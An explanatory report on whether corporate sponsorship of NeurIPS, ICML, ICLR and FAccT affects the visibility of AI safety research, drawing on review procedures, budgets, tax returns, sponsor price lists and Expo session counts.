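# Corporate sponsorship of machine learning conferences and the visibility of safety research

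## The four conferences, safety research and the question of influence

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, publish most of their important work at a few large yearly conferences. Companies help fund these conferences, employ many of the authors and reviewers, and recruit attendees. A sponsor is an organisation that gives a conference money in return for listed benefits, such as a stand in the exhibition hall. NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, calls its sponsors exhibitors. It is unclear whether companies' money and presence affect which AI safety research the conferences accept and feature, and which of it people notice. Few studies have tested this directly, so any answer depends largely on identifying where in the making of a programme a company could have an effect.

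### The conferences

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and covers machine learning broadly. NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions, 5,290 accepted papers and about 26,400 registrants for the 2025 meeting. The 2010 meeting drew 1,354 people. The 2026 meeting runs from December 6 to 13, with its main site in Sydney and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris.

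A volunteer committee organises each year's conference, as NeurIPS (2026) explained in its August newsletter, with the support of a standing body, the NeurIPS Foundation. The two do not always act together. In 2026 the authors' handbook linked to a US sanctions tool that was far broader than the law required, which alarmed many researchers. In its apology on the *2026 Conference* page, NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication between the Foundation and its lawyers, and added that the organising committee was sad to learn of it.

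ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has much the same scope. The International Machine Learning Society runs it, according to NeuronFeed's *ICML 2026*. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions, 6,552 accepted papers and 20,456 people on site for the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. General registration sold out for the first time. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is younger. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, founded it in 2012. The encyclopaedia article *International Conference on Learning Representations* ranks it with NeurIPS and ICML as one of the field's three leading venues. The 2026 conference had 19,525 submissions and, according to ICLR (2026), 9,954 participants.

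The Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) brings computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars to study how algorithms affect society (Oxford Internet Institute, *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026*, 2026). It is far smaller than the other three conferences. FAccT (2026) reported receiving a record 985 submissions and accepting 325.

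In machine learning, the conference paper is the main publication, while in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. Machine learning conferences review full papers, publish them in proceedings, and work to a fixed timetable. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a deadline of May 6 for submissions and September 24 for decisions. That speed matters in a field where a result can look old within a year. The conferences' higher standing shows in the NeurIPS Journal Track, which gives papers already accepted by journals a place at the conference. NeurIPS (2026) listed 88 such papers for this year and gave "increased visibility" as one reason for the track.

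### How a programme comes together

NeurIPS documents its procedure most fully, in its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages without acknowledgements, where funders would usually appear. They supply a statement of funding and competing interests only with the final version, after acceptance. FAccT (2026) likewise tells authors to leave competing interests out at submission. Reviewers therefore cannot favour or discount a paper because of who funded it.

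Next, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and matching software assigns them. A conflict rule hides each submission from anyone who has shared an institution with one of its authors in the past three years. This keeps a Google employee from reviewing a Google paper, but not from reviewing a competitor's paper or an academic's criticism of a Google product.

The reviewers' scores go to an area chair, a senior volunteer who weighs the reviews of a group of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs hold most of the power. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) told them that their judgement "largely determines our program". An area chair may go against even unanimous reviewers if the written justification is as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across the group they oversee, and the programme chairs settle the hard cases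 and approve the full set of decisions.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that area chairs often argued for accepting papers on which the reviewers disagreed, and often succeeded. They also got some highly rated papers rejected after finding flaws that the reviewers had missed. The main track that year had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. FAccT gives its area chairs similar discretion, and its programme chairs admitted that some authors were confused when their papers were rejected despite good scores.

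The NeurIPS handbook asks area chairs to correct for bias in the reviews, because "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", to the benefit of mainstream work. The organisers already assume that a paper's subject affects its chances, and their explanation doesn't involve sponsors.

After acceptance, much smaller groups take over:

- **Orals and spotlights.** Most accepted papers get a poster. The programme chairs, usually on the advice of area chairs, pick a few for a talk on stage (an oral) or a lesser distinction (a spotlight).
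- **Invited talks.** Organisers simply choose the speakers. There is no submission and no blind review. NeurIPS (2026) announced 13 of them for its three sites, and at FAccT the programme chairs make the choice.
- **Awards.** A committee decides. At ICLR a named panel under Gautam Kamath selected the outstanding papers of 2026.
- **Workshops.** These are one-day meetings on a single theme, which outside organisers propose. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 out of 477 proposals, with 353 reviewers. The reviewers rated the quality of organisers and speakers, so names counted openly, and the selectors also sought a balance among research areas. Each workshop then runs its own call for papers.

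NeurIPS also has an Expo, where sponsors present their own talks and demonstrations. It takes up the opening day in Sydney, according to the conference calendar.

Thousands of people, mostly judging anonymous papers, decide which submissions are accepted, while a handful of people choose the invited speakers and know who they are. A sponsor would therefore find it much easier to influence the invited talks than paper acceptance.

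### What counts as safety research

Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems that behave in unintended or dangerous ways. It includes oversight, robustness, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Responsible AI is a wider label that also covers fairness, privacy, transparency, and accountability.

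The conferences do not use these words consistently. In the NeurIPS code of ethics, "safety" is a heading about whether people could use a technology to injure or kill, which is a question for the author of any paper at all. A count of safety papers therefore depends heavily on the definition behind it. Six titles from the 2026 Journal Track show how much, if one sorts them by title alone:

| Title (shortened) | Subject | Alignment | Safety research | Responsible AI |
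|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLMGuard* | Detecting malicious prompts to models that handle images and text | no | yes | yes |
| *RPP: A Certified Poisoned-Sample Detection Framework* | Finding training data that an attacker has planted | no | yes | yes |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Tracing the parts of a network behind a given behaviour | no | arguable | arguable |
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Scoring how much AI developers disclose | no | no | yes |
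| *Demographic parity in regression and classification* | A mathematical criterion of fairness between groups | no | no | yes |
| *Align and Distill* | Object detection in unfamiliar kinds of images | no | no | no |

Depending on the category, the same six papers include no alignment papers, two or three safety papers, or four or five responsible AI papers. A keyword search would do even worse. Three of the 88 titles in the full list contain some form of "align", and all three papers are about computer vision. None of the titles contains "safety", although *VLMGuard* is plainly a safety paper.

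How much of the work at FAccT counts as safety research depends almost entirely on the definition. Its 325 papers fall into six focus areas, the largest being evaluations (115 papers) and people's experiences of and interactions with systems (78). Almost all the papers would count as responsible AI, but one would have to read them to tell how many are safety research in the narrower sense. Before accepting a finding that "safety" does better at FAccT than at ICML, a reader would need to check which definition it used.

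### Three kinds of visibility

Visibility can mean acceptance to a programme, prominence within it, or the attention that a paper gets afterwards.

Acceptance is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see what a conference turned down. The *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference data, has records for 5,275 accepted papers but only 251 rejected ones, although over 16,000 were rejected or withdrawn. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Outsiders can therefore count the safety papers that got in, but cannot work out whether they got in at a higher or lower rate than other papers. ICLR is an exception because it reviews in the open, but its acceptance rate depends on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR (2026) gave a rate of 27.4 per cent, which is 5,355 papers out of all submissions. Authors withdrew about 5,000 papers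 before any decision, and 39 per cent of the papers that received a decision were accepted.

Prominent slots are scarcer than acceptances. Paper Copilot lists 683 spotlights and 77 orals at NeurIPS 2025, so fewer than one in sixty accepted papers was presented as a talk. An accepted alignment paper shown as a poster among thousands of others is not very visible.

Later attention includes citations and press coverage, which nobody at the conference decides. It can take years to appear. NeurIPS gave its 2025 Test of Time award to a 2015 paper on object detection with more than 56,700 citations. A topic may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a company may affect one without affecting the others. For instance, sponsoring a workshop might bring a topic an audience without changing which papers the main track accepts.

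### Four explanations for a link

Suppose that the topics on a programme do turn out to match the interests of its sponsors. At least four stories would fit.

1. **Sponsors sway decisions.** Organisers who need the money choose speakers or workshops that a sponsor will like, perhaps without anyone asking them to.
2. **Companies sponsor venues that already suit them.** The topics came first and the money followed.
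3. **Companies act through the people they employ.** Their staff write papers, review them and chair committees, and would go on doing so if the sponsorship stopped tomorrow.
4. **Sponsors and researchers follow the same interests.** A method starts to work, and everyone turns to it at once.

None of these determines whether sponsorship makes safety research more or less visible. A company with a large alignment team has reason to want alignment research on the programme, but perhaps less reason to want audits of its own products there.

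These explanations also overlap in practice. Microsoft (2026) announced its sponsorship of ICML 2026, advertised its accepted papers there, and listed its employee Miroslav Dudik as a programme chair. According to AI Scholar's *ACM FAccT 2026*, Michael Madaio, one of FAccT's programme chairs that year, worked at Google. Neither appointment is evidence that a company steered the programme, but anyone who correlated these companies' sponsorship with the topics on the programme would be measuring several links between company and conference at once.

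The field's history supports the shared-interest explanation. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed twelve researchers from universities and companies about industry's effect on the field. One compared the craze for neural networks to finding a hammer and hitting everything with it. By Work's account, nearly every major American corporation in the 1980s had an AI group that used or explored expert systems, programs that reason from stored facts and rules. Faith in these systems then waned, and by the 1990s companies associated AI with hype. Work found the interviewees through one another's recommendations and stresses that they are not a representative sample. Money and fashion also rose and fell together, so the history doesn't show which led. It does make it as plausible that company involvement changes which questions people study, an agenda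 effect, as that it biases how they judge the answers.

The most obvious test of whether sponsorship influences a conference's topics is a large sponsor's withdrawal. If the topics shift over the next year or two while those at sister conferences stay the same, the money probably mattered. If the topics had already shifted before the sponsor left, it looks more like the company dropped a venue that no longer suited it. In practice, the effect of one sponsor leaving could easily be hidden by a conference's growth. ICLR's submissions, for example, rose from 11,603 to 19,525 in a single year.

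Because a rule change has a known date, researchers can compare conference programmes before and after it to test for sponsor influence. One such change is the adoption of a separation rule, a written ban on sponsors taking part in decisions about the scientific programme. If sponsors had been swaying organisers, the rule should change the invited talks and workshops but hardly affect the blind-reviewed papers. If companies act through their employees, it should change nothing, and researchers would instead look at what happens when a conference tightens its conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers.

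Comparing blind with open review tests the narrower question of whether a famous company's name impresses reviewers. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, so if the company's name matters, its papers should do better when reviewers can see it. But blinding doesn't hide a paper's topic. A reviewer who builds language models may well prefer papers about language models, even without knowing who wrote the papers. Detecting that preference would require sorting scores by the reviewer's employer, and conferences keep reviewers' identities confidential.

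During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The chairs reset all scores to what they had been before the authors' replies and gave every paper a new area chair. That was a reasonable way to protect the decisions, but it also erased most of what the leak might have revealed about the effect of names on reviews.

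A deliberate experiment would be better. The NeurIPS programme chairs already run randomised trials on their review process, with approval from an ethics board; the 2026 trial is on reviewers' use of language models. They could use the same method to assign comparable papers at random to company and university reviewers and compare the scores by topic.

Testing the shared-interest explanation requires comparing the conferences with venues that have no exhibition hall, such as journals. If safety topics grow as fast in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as they do at NeurIPS, sponsorship probably isn't driving that growth. The companies could still have influence through their employees, many of whom write and review for both.

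## Who pays for the conferences and how much they depend on it

How much pressure sponsors could put on a conference depends largely on how much it needs their money. NeurIPS has published a line-by-line budget, and the foundation behind it files public tax returns, so for NeurIPS, at least, one can estimate roughly what would happen if the sponsors left.

### The 2019 budget without its sponsors

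NeurIPS (2020) published the budget for its December 2019 conference in Vancouver, which took in about $9 million, of which $5.3 million came from registration fees and $3.7 million from sponsors. The core conference cost $3.4 million, including rent, food, streaming and the invited speakers. Stands for sponsors and the Expo cost $1.1 million. Another $1.5 million went to student travel, childcare and support for groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. That left a surplus of $3 million.

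According to NeurIPS, registration fees alone pay for the core conference, while sponsors alone pay for the stands and the Expo and also cover most of the student and diversity support. By this account, no sponsor's money went to the invited talks, the part of the programme that a sponsor could most easily influence.

Now take the sponsors away. The stands and the Expo go with them, since nobody is left to use them.

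| $ million | 2019 as it was | 2019 without sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fees | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sponsors | 3.7 | 0 |
| Core conference | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Stands and Expo | −1.1 | 0 |
| Student and diversity support | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Left over** | **3.0** | **0.4** |

Without sponsorship, fees would still have covered the core conference and left $1.9 million, enough for all the student and diversity support. The only loss to NeurIPS would have been most of its surplus.

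But NeurIPS attributes about half of the 2019 surplus to a 30 per cent rise in registrations over 2018. Without that rise or any sponsors, the conference would have run a deficit of about $1.1 million. Fees would still have paid for the core conference, but organisers would have had to draw on savings or cut most of the student and diversity support. The calculation also assumes that losing sponsors would not reduce attendance. Some people attend partly to meet employers, so a NeurIPS with no exhibition hall might sell fewer tickets.

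Organisers could also have raised fees. About 13,000 people attended in 2019, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet, so fees averaged roughly $410 per person and sponsorship added about $285. Keeping the full surplus without sponsors would have meant raising fees by another $200 per person, or about half. The increase would matter little to a company paying an employee's expenses, but it would matter to a student without a travel grant. Losing the sponsors would probably have affected who could afford to attend more than what they heard there.

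ICLR (2025) thanked sponsors for paying for free registrations and travel grants for students and disadvantaged researchers, and ICML (2025) credited its exhibitors with making it possible for students to attend. Neither said how much money was involved.

ICML's sponsorship income can be roughly estimated from its price list. In 2026 ICML charged $80,000 for a Platinum sponsorship and $45,000 for a Gold one. The 2025 exhibitor list has 11 companies at Diamond, the tier above Platinum, 11 at Platinum and 20 at Gold. If all of them had paid full 2026 prices, and Diamond cost the same as Platinum, the total would have been about $2.7 million. A little over 8,000 people attended in 2025, so that is around $300 per attendee, close to the NeurIPS figure for 2019. The true total could be noticeably different, since Diamond surely costs more and prices may have risen between the two years.

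### The tax returns

The 2019 budget is for a conference half the size of the one in 2025. ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc*, which compiles the foundation's tax returns, is a better source for how dependence on sponsorship has changed. The foundation's financial year ends in May, so each return covers the conference of the previous December.

The return for the year to May 2020 lists $3.66 million in contributions and $5.34 million in programme revenue, which closely matches the 2019 budget, so "contributions" seems to mean sponsors' money. The match also suggests that the returns leave out income from ICML and ICLR, although NeurIPS said in 2020 that its foundation managed those conferences too.

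| Year to May | Conference covered | Contributions | Share of revenue | Contributions per attendee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014, Montreal | $0.16M | 13.9% | $60 |
| 2016 | 2015, Montreal | $0.35M | 17.9% | $91 |
| 2017 | 2016, Barcelona | $0.79M | 22.9% | $151 |
| 2018 | 2017, Long Beach | $1.73M | 33.9% | $216 |
| 2019 | 2018, Montreal | $2.95M | 41.7% | $341 |
| 2020 | 2019, Vancouver | $3.66M | 38.5% | $281 |
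| 2021 | 2020, online | $0.84M | 23.7% | $37 |
| 2022 | 2021, online | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 2023 | 2022, New Orleans | $1.97M | 27.4% | $128 |
| 2024 | 2023, New Orleans | $2.75M | 25.3% | $168 |

NeurIPS depended most on its sponsors in 2018. Over the previous four years, attendance had more than tripled and sponsors' contributions had grown 19-fold. Sponsorship never fully recovered after the pandemic moved the conference online. In 2023, NeurIPS had nearly twice as many attendees as in 2018 but received slightly less from sponsors, even before adjusting for inflation.

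The zero for the 2021 conference is suspicious. A non-profit can record exhibitors' payments as programme revenue, and if the foundation did so that year, the return understates what sponsors paid. Other years' returns could have the same problem, though the latest on ProPublica's page, which covers the 2023 conference, probably doesn't understate sponsorship by much. Programme revenue per attendee was about $400 for that conference, almost the same as in 2019, which leaves little room for large exhibitor payments in that figure. The return predates the much larger 2025 conference, which brought in more fees and presumably more sponsors.

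The foundation's savings may matter more than the yearly share. Net assets rose from $1.7 million in May 2014 to $17.1 million in May 2024, a gain of $15.3 million. Contributions over the same ten years totaled $15.2 million. The foundation therefore saved about as much as sponsors gave, while fees and investment income covered nearly all of its spending, including the stands and Expo.

NeurIPS keeps enough in reserve to survive the total loss of a meeting, because it signs contracts with venues and hotels up to five years ahead and makes large nonrefundable down payments. By May 2024 the reserve would have covered about two years of spending at that year's rate. It also earned $1.3 million in investment income, nearly half as much as the sponsors contributed.

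Without contributions, the foundation would have roughly broken even in the year to May 2024 and lost about $470,000 the year before. It has $17 million in the bank and could absorb losses of that size for a long time. On these figures, it can afford to turn down a sponsor that asks for something improper. It is less clear whether the people running a particular year's conference would feel free to do so, since they are volunteers with that year's student grants to fund.

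### Whether it matters which money pays for what

The most direct case that sponsorship gives companies too much power is K. Jazwinska's 2022 blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* Jazwinska argued that when a field relies on large companies for money, those companies help decide which questions its researchers ask. Jazwinska conceded that company funding doesn't by itself compromise anyone's research, and called for better safeguards at conferences because refusing all industry money was considered unrealistic.

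The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied in the comments that the post offered no evidence of control over the research agenda. He wrote that every conference he had been involved with paid its core costs out of registration fees. Company money went to things like student travel grants, which organisers could scale up or down or cut entirely, so the conferences could still function without the donations. The NeurIPS Foundation's tax returns for the years to May 2017 and May 2018 list Dietterich as a member of its advisory board, so he was in a position to know but also had some stake in the answer.

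The 2019 budget supports Dietterich on the narrow point, but money is interchangeable, so a sponsor's dollar for travel grants frees a dollar of fees for something else. Another commenter, signing as "Less Cynical", made a similar point in the same thread. If conferences gave no travel awards, some of the cost would fall on research grants, so organisers have a lot of leeway in describing what sponsors pay for.

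NeurIPS's own figures strengthen the objection. Sponsors gave $3.7 million in 2019. Stands, the Expo, and student and diversity support cost at most $2.6 million in total, so at least $1.1 million of the sponsors' money must have gone into the surplus. NeurIPS planned to spend much of that surplus in 2020 on lower registration fees and the cost of going online. So even if fees alone paid for the core conference in 2019, sponsors' money from that year helped pay for the next one.

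The official division between fees and sponsorship is therefore weak evidence that the programme is insulated from sponsors. Dietterich's conclusion that the conference could run without sponsors still holds, because it depends on the totals rather than on which dollars pay for the invited speakers. Because the money is interchangeable, sponsors make the whole event cheaper, which gives organisers a reason to keep them happy. Sponsors would have much more influence if the conference could not open without them.

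Less Cynical also thought that conference sponsorship was the wrong thing to worry about, since companies spend much more on employing researchers who publish at the conferences. In *Google at ICML 2026* (2026), Google Research announced that Google was a Diamond sponsor and that its researchers were presenting over 130 accepted papers and taking part in 27 workshops. The salaries and computing behind those papers must have cost far more than the sponsorship. If Google affects which topics ICML covers, it seems more likely to do so through the papers than through the sponsorship.

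### Sponsorship across computer science

Machine learning conferences attract unusually many sponsors, even for computer science. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, collected sponsor lists from conference websites and printed proceedings for 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The dataset has 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies, counting each company once per conference per year. All but four of the conferences had a corporate sponsor at some point.

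The share of conferences with corporate sponsors rose from under half to over 70 per cent between 2005 and 2009, and the number of different sponsors nearly doubled between 2015 and 2019. Sponsorship declined moderately after 2020, which Wang attributes partly to the pandemic. The decline is consistent with the NeurIPS tax returns. Much of the growth went to a few events. The computer vision conference CVPR had more than 100 corporate sponsors in 2017, the most of any meeting in the dataset.

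Fewer than a fifth of the companies made 80 per cent of the sponsorships. Wang also measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, if every company sponsors equally often, to 1, if one company does all the sponsoring. The coefficient was 0.76 for companies and 0.49 for conferences, so sponsorships were spread more evenly across conferences than across companies.

Machine learning and computer vision conferences gained sponsors rapidly after 2015. Conferences on the theory of computation, which studies what computers can and can't do efficiently, each had about as many sponsors in 2024 as in 2000, but those sponsors came from a shrinking number of companies.

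Wang then scored the conferences with an algorithm that ranks a conference highly if it attracts important sponsors, and a sponsor highly if it backs important conferences. CVPR and NeurIPS scored far higher than the rest. Sponsorship scores closely tracked academic impact among machine learning conferences, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation was 0.10 among theory conferences.

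The contrast is easiest to explain if companies sponsor conferences that already suit them. They need people who can train models more than people who prove lower bounds, so they go to the best-known machine learning conferences and mostly ignore theory. Consistent with this, attendance at NeurIPS nearly doubled between 2013 and 2015, when contributions were still below a fifth of the foundation's revenue, and most of the sponsors' money arrived over the next four years. But contributions were already growing quickly from a tiny base, so the order of events is only suggestive. Sponsors could also still have influenced the field once they arrived.

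Wang's data are also rather coarse for this purpose. Wang records sponsorships but not their dollar value, so the cheapest tier counts as much as the most expensive. Wang also left out pure exhibitors, which is awkward for NeurIPS because it now calls its sponsors "exhibitors". A company that changes its name counts as a new company, so Facebook and Meta would be two sponsors, and records from before 2005 are hard to find. Wang warns that industry funding may narrow research agendas but cites Jazwinska's post for this, so the warning adds no new evidence.

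Jazwinska had compiled a smaller dataset of sponsors of the top 25 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. The ten organizations that sponsored the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind, but no charities or government agencies. The US National Science Foundation, the only non-corporate body among the most frequent and generous supporters, sponsored 11 meetings and typically gave each $15,000 to $25,000. The leading companies often gave $50,000 or more.

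Jazwinska couldn't work out exact totals because conferences report amounts inconsistently or not at all. For example, a Platinum sponsor of one database conference in 2021 might have paid anything from $16,000 to $31,999. The ranking also favors companies that sponsor many conferences, such as a large software company with an interest in every branch of computing. A firm that spends heavily on just three or four conferences won't appear near the top, and many of the biggest spenders at machine learning conferences are now firms like this.

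### From technology companies to trading firms

In 2019 the two Diamond sponsors of ICML were Facebook and a health start-up called doc.ai. By 2024 the top tier was mostly quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell in financial markets. Butcher (2024), in *The big hirers of machine learning talent in 2024 are very different*, reported that the tier included Jane Street, Citadel, Jump Trading and D. E. Shaw, alongside Google and Microsoft. Attendees told Butcher they were struck by how much less the big technology companies were spending than in the recent past. The 2024 ICML list has Amazon, ByteDance and the bank HSBC one tier down.

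The same firms recur across the three large conferences. The table sorts the Diamond tier of each list by industry.

| Diamond exhibitors | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading and investment firms | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Large technology companies | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| AI start-ups and suppliers of data or computing | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Vehicles and robots | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Research institutes and non-profits | 5 | 1 | 0 |
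| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **11** | **12** |

Trading firms are a majority of the Diamond tier at ICML and ICLR. At NeurIPS they are about a quarter of it, and at least a dozen more appear in the lower tiers. The ICLR column is less certain than the others because the ICLR list has no names under its highest heading, "Double Diamond", and omits Amazon, Tencent and Meta, which 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple showcased at ICLR 2026* (2026) named among the sponsors. Technology companies probably had a larger share there than the table suggests.

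Trading firms come to conferences to hire. Tower Research wrote in *Tower Connects with the Global AI Community at ICML 2026* (2026) that sponsoring the conference let it meet prospective job applicants. At its stand, it ran a timed contest in which visitors had to spot a model that had fitted its training data too closely. Technology companies recruit at conferences too. At ICLR 2026, Apple put out iPads so that visitors could scan a code and apply for a job, and 9to5Mac found that most companies on the floor were doing something similar.

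Financial firms pay for top-tier sponsorship, but Butcher noticed that none of the topics under discussion at ICML 2024 seemed to involve financial services. This is one reporter's impression of one programme, but it counts against the idea that paying for the top tier is enough to get a sponsor's subject on the programme.

It doesn't count against subtler ones, because trading firms may not want talks on their subject. Butcher suggests they would rather not show competitors what they are doing. A company that builds language models, by contrast, might well care whether a prominent talk presents its safety methods as a success or its products as a danger.

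### What the AI developers spend

OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known specialists in advanced AI, hardly appear on the sponsor lists, although companies developing the most advanced AI are the obvious ones to suspect of wanting influence over safety research. OpenAI is on the NeurIPS (2025) list at Bronze, the lowest of the ordinary tiers. Anthropic has no entry, but the list consists of exhibitors' descriptions of themselves, so a company that supplied none might be missing. The ICML (2025) list, which gives plain names, doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta at any tier.

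MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, sponsored NeurIPS 2025 one tier above OpenAI. It also exhibited at ICLR 2026, in a tier open only to academic institutions and start-ups. Some of the sponsorship money at these conferences therefore comes from people working to get more alignment research done. It is a small part of the total, but it bought MATS a stand at two of the field's largest meetings, where it could recruit for alignment.

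OpenAI and Anthropic probably spend so little on sponsorship because they don't need the publicity. Cost can't be the reason, since a Platinum place at ICML is $80,000. At NeurIPS 2025, the coding-model start-up poolside took a Diamond place and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, took a Platinum one, while OpenAI took Bronze. This pattern fits sponsorship meant to attract applicants, because less famous companies gain more from a large stand. If sponsors were trying to win favour with the organisers, OpenAI would probably have bought a higher tier.

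So the idea that AI developers buy influence through sponsorship looks weak for OpenAI and Anthropic. It remains possible for Google and Microsoft, which appear in the Diamond tier on all three lists and develop advanced models of their own. But the trading firms' sponsorship reduces any leverage those two have. At ICML 2025, Google was one of 42 exhibitors in the top three tiers. If it had withdrawn because it objected to an invited talk, the conference would probably have lost a few per cent of its sponsorship income. Seven trading firms would still have been Diamond sponsors, and they had no obvious reason to care about the talk.

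A joint withdrawal by all the technology companies would hurt more, especially at NeurIPS, where they make up the largest group in the top tier. They would need a shared grievance to attempt it, and they don't seem to have one about much of safety research. In the reply to Jazwinska, Dietterich listed goals he thought universities, companies and governments already shared, including making systems more robust, interpretable, private and secure. Several of these are central to safety research. Sponsors have no reason to keep such work off a programme, and if more of it appears, it would be hard to tell whether their money contributed.

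Dietterich saw more conflict over research on the social effects of AI and on who gains or loses power when companies deploy it. He thought that only a few corporations had the courage to fund that work, and that researchers who took the money should be prepared to lose it. If sponsorship does suppress anything, one would expect it to be this kind of research, and FAccT publishes far more of it than the three larger conferences do.

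## What sponsors receive at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and what the rules forbid

NeurIPS and ICML publish price lists for sponsors, which offer floor space, tickets, publicity and access to job seekers. Neither list offers a place in the main programme, which would be the most direct way for a sponsor to influence it. If the conferences sold such places, their price lists would probably include them. ICLR ranks its exhibitors in tiers similar to those at NeurIPS and ICML.

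### The price lists

The NeurIPS price list has 2024 in its heading but gives 2025 dates for the Expo, so the prices probably applied to the 2025 meeting. The ICML prices are for 2026.

| Tier | NeurIPS | ICML | Stand | Interview room, right to apply to the Expo | Database of CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | $90,000 | $100,000 | About 6 m by 6 m | yes | yes |
| Platinum | $50,000 | $80,000 | Half that size | yes | yes |
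| Gold | $35,000 | $45,000 | A quarter of that size | no | yes |
| Silver | $22,000 | $30,000 | As Gold at NeurIPS; a panel, screen and table at ICML | no | yes |
| Bronze | $12,000 | $20,000 | None at NeurIPS; a shared table at ICML | no | yes |
| Ruby | – | $18,000 | None | no | yes |
| Book publisher | $1,100 | $1,000 | A table in a shared space | no | no |

Every tier above book publisher also includes the company's name or logo on the conference website and some free registrations. Bronze sponsors get two at either conference, while Diamond sponsors get 16 at NeurIPS and 20 at ICML. A NeurIPS exhibitor can pay another $10,000 or $20,000 for a lounge that includes a phone charger with its logo.

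With Diamond at $100,000, the rough estimate of ICML's 2025 sponsorship income rises from $2.7 million to about $2.9 million.

The cheaper sponsorship tiers at NeurIPS have risen most in price in percentage terms. *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024), a study of companies at computer science conferences, gives the 2017 prices as $80,000 for Diamond, $40,000 for Platinum, $20,000 for Gold, $10,000 for Silver and $5,000 for Bronze. Diamond has since gone up by an eighth, while Bronze has more than doubled. Attendance has roughly tripled, so a Diamond sponsor now pays much less per attendee. In 2017, 84 sponsors paid a total of $1.76 million, an average of about $21,000. The typical sponsor was therefore somewhere in the middle of the range and had no right to present anything.

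### How the Expo works

Expo sessions at NeurIPS don't go through the main review process. Only Diamond and Platinum exhibitors may apply to hold one, so eligibility costs at least $50,000. This excludes some organisations with an interest in safety. In 2025, the alignment training programme MATS sponsored at Silver and OpenAI sponsored at Bronze, so neither could have applied.

Paying for a top tier doesn't guarantee an Expo slot. In its call for 2026, NeurIPS says an "Expo team" will review applications for diversity of thought and organisations. The call rules out purely sales or marketing content. It doesn't name the team's members or mention outside reviewers. Applications closed on October 8 and answers were due a week later, while authors in the main track waited 20 weeks for theirs.

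In 2025 NeurIPS let sponsors submit multiple applications for its Expo. In 2026 each sponsor may submit at most three: one for a talk or panel, one for a demonstration and one for a workshop. The Expo has also shrunk from two days to one, and there is no Expo at the satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris.

NeurIPS labels sponsors' sessions on its schedule with terms such as "Expo Talk Panel" and "Expo Workshop" to distinguish them from invited talks, orals and ordinary workshops. Amazon's web page on NeurIPS 2025 also lists the company's sessions under a separate "Expo day" heading. The timetable separates sponsors' sessions from the rest of the program less clearly. On December 2, 2025, NeurIPS held Expo talks before and after the tutorials, and sponsors' demonstrations overlapped with the afternoon tutorials. The next day, Expo sessions ran during both of the main poster sessions, so sponsors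 competed with accepted papers for an audience.

### How much of the Expo concerns safety

Because sponsors propose the sessions, the Expo gives some idea of which topics they want to promote. NeurIPS's *Expo* programme for 2025 lists 47 sessions. Sorted by main subject, on the basis of their published descriptions, they divide as follows:

| Main subject | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Building, running and testing models, including image and video generators | 16 |
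| Robots, vehicles and models of the physical world | 7 |
| AI agents and tools for software or data engineering | 6 |
| Safety research | 5 |
| Retail, media, supply chains and surveillance | 4 |
| Fairness, trustworthy evaluation and creators' rights | 4 |
| Biology and chemistry | 3 |
| Arguably safety research | 2 |
| **Total** | **47** |

About one session in nine was on safety:

- *GRAID* generates examples of harmful text, which developers can use to train filters.
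- *SCOPE* restricts what AI agents may do in settings such as banks and hospitals.
- *AI Steerability 360*, presented with a companion toolkit for explaining a model's outputs, helps developers change how a language model behaves.
- *Soft Prompts for On-Device Content Moderation* reduces harmful output from a model running on a phone.
- *ContextForge* is a security layer that checks what agents receive and which tools they use.

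The two arguable cases are a framework that holds agents to fixed rules and a tool that checks AI-written commands before they run. If they are included, seven sessions, or 15 per cent, are about safety. Eleven, or nearly a quarter, fit the wider label of responsible AI. Another reader might classify a session or two differently, which would matter with numbers this small.

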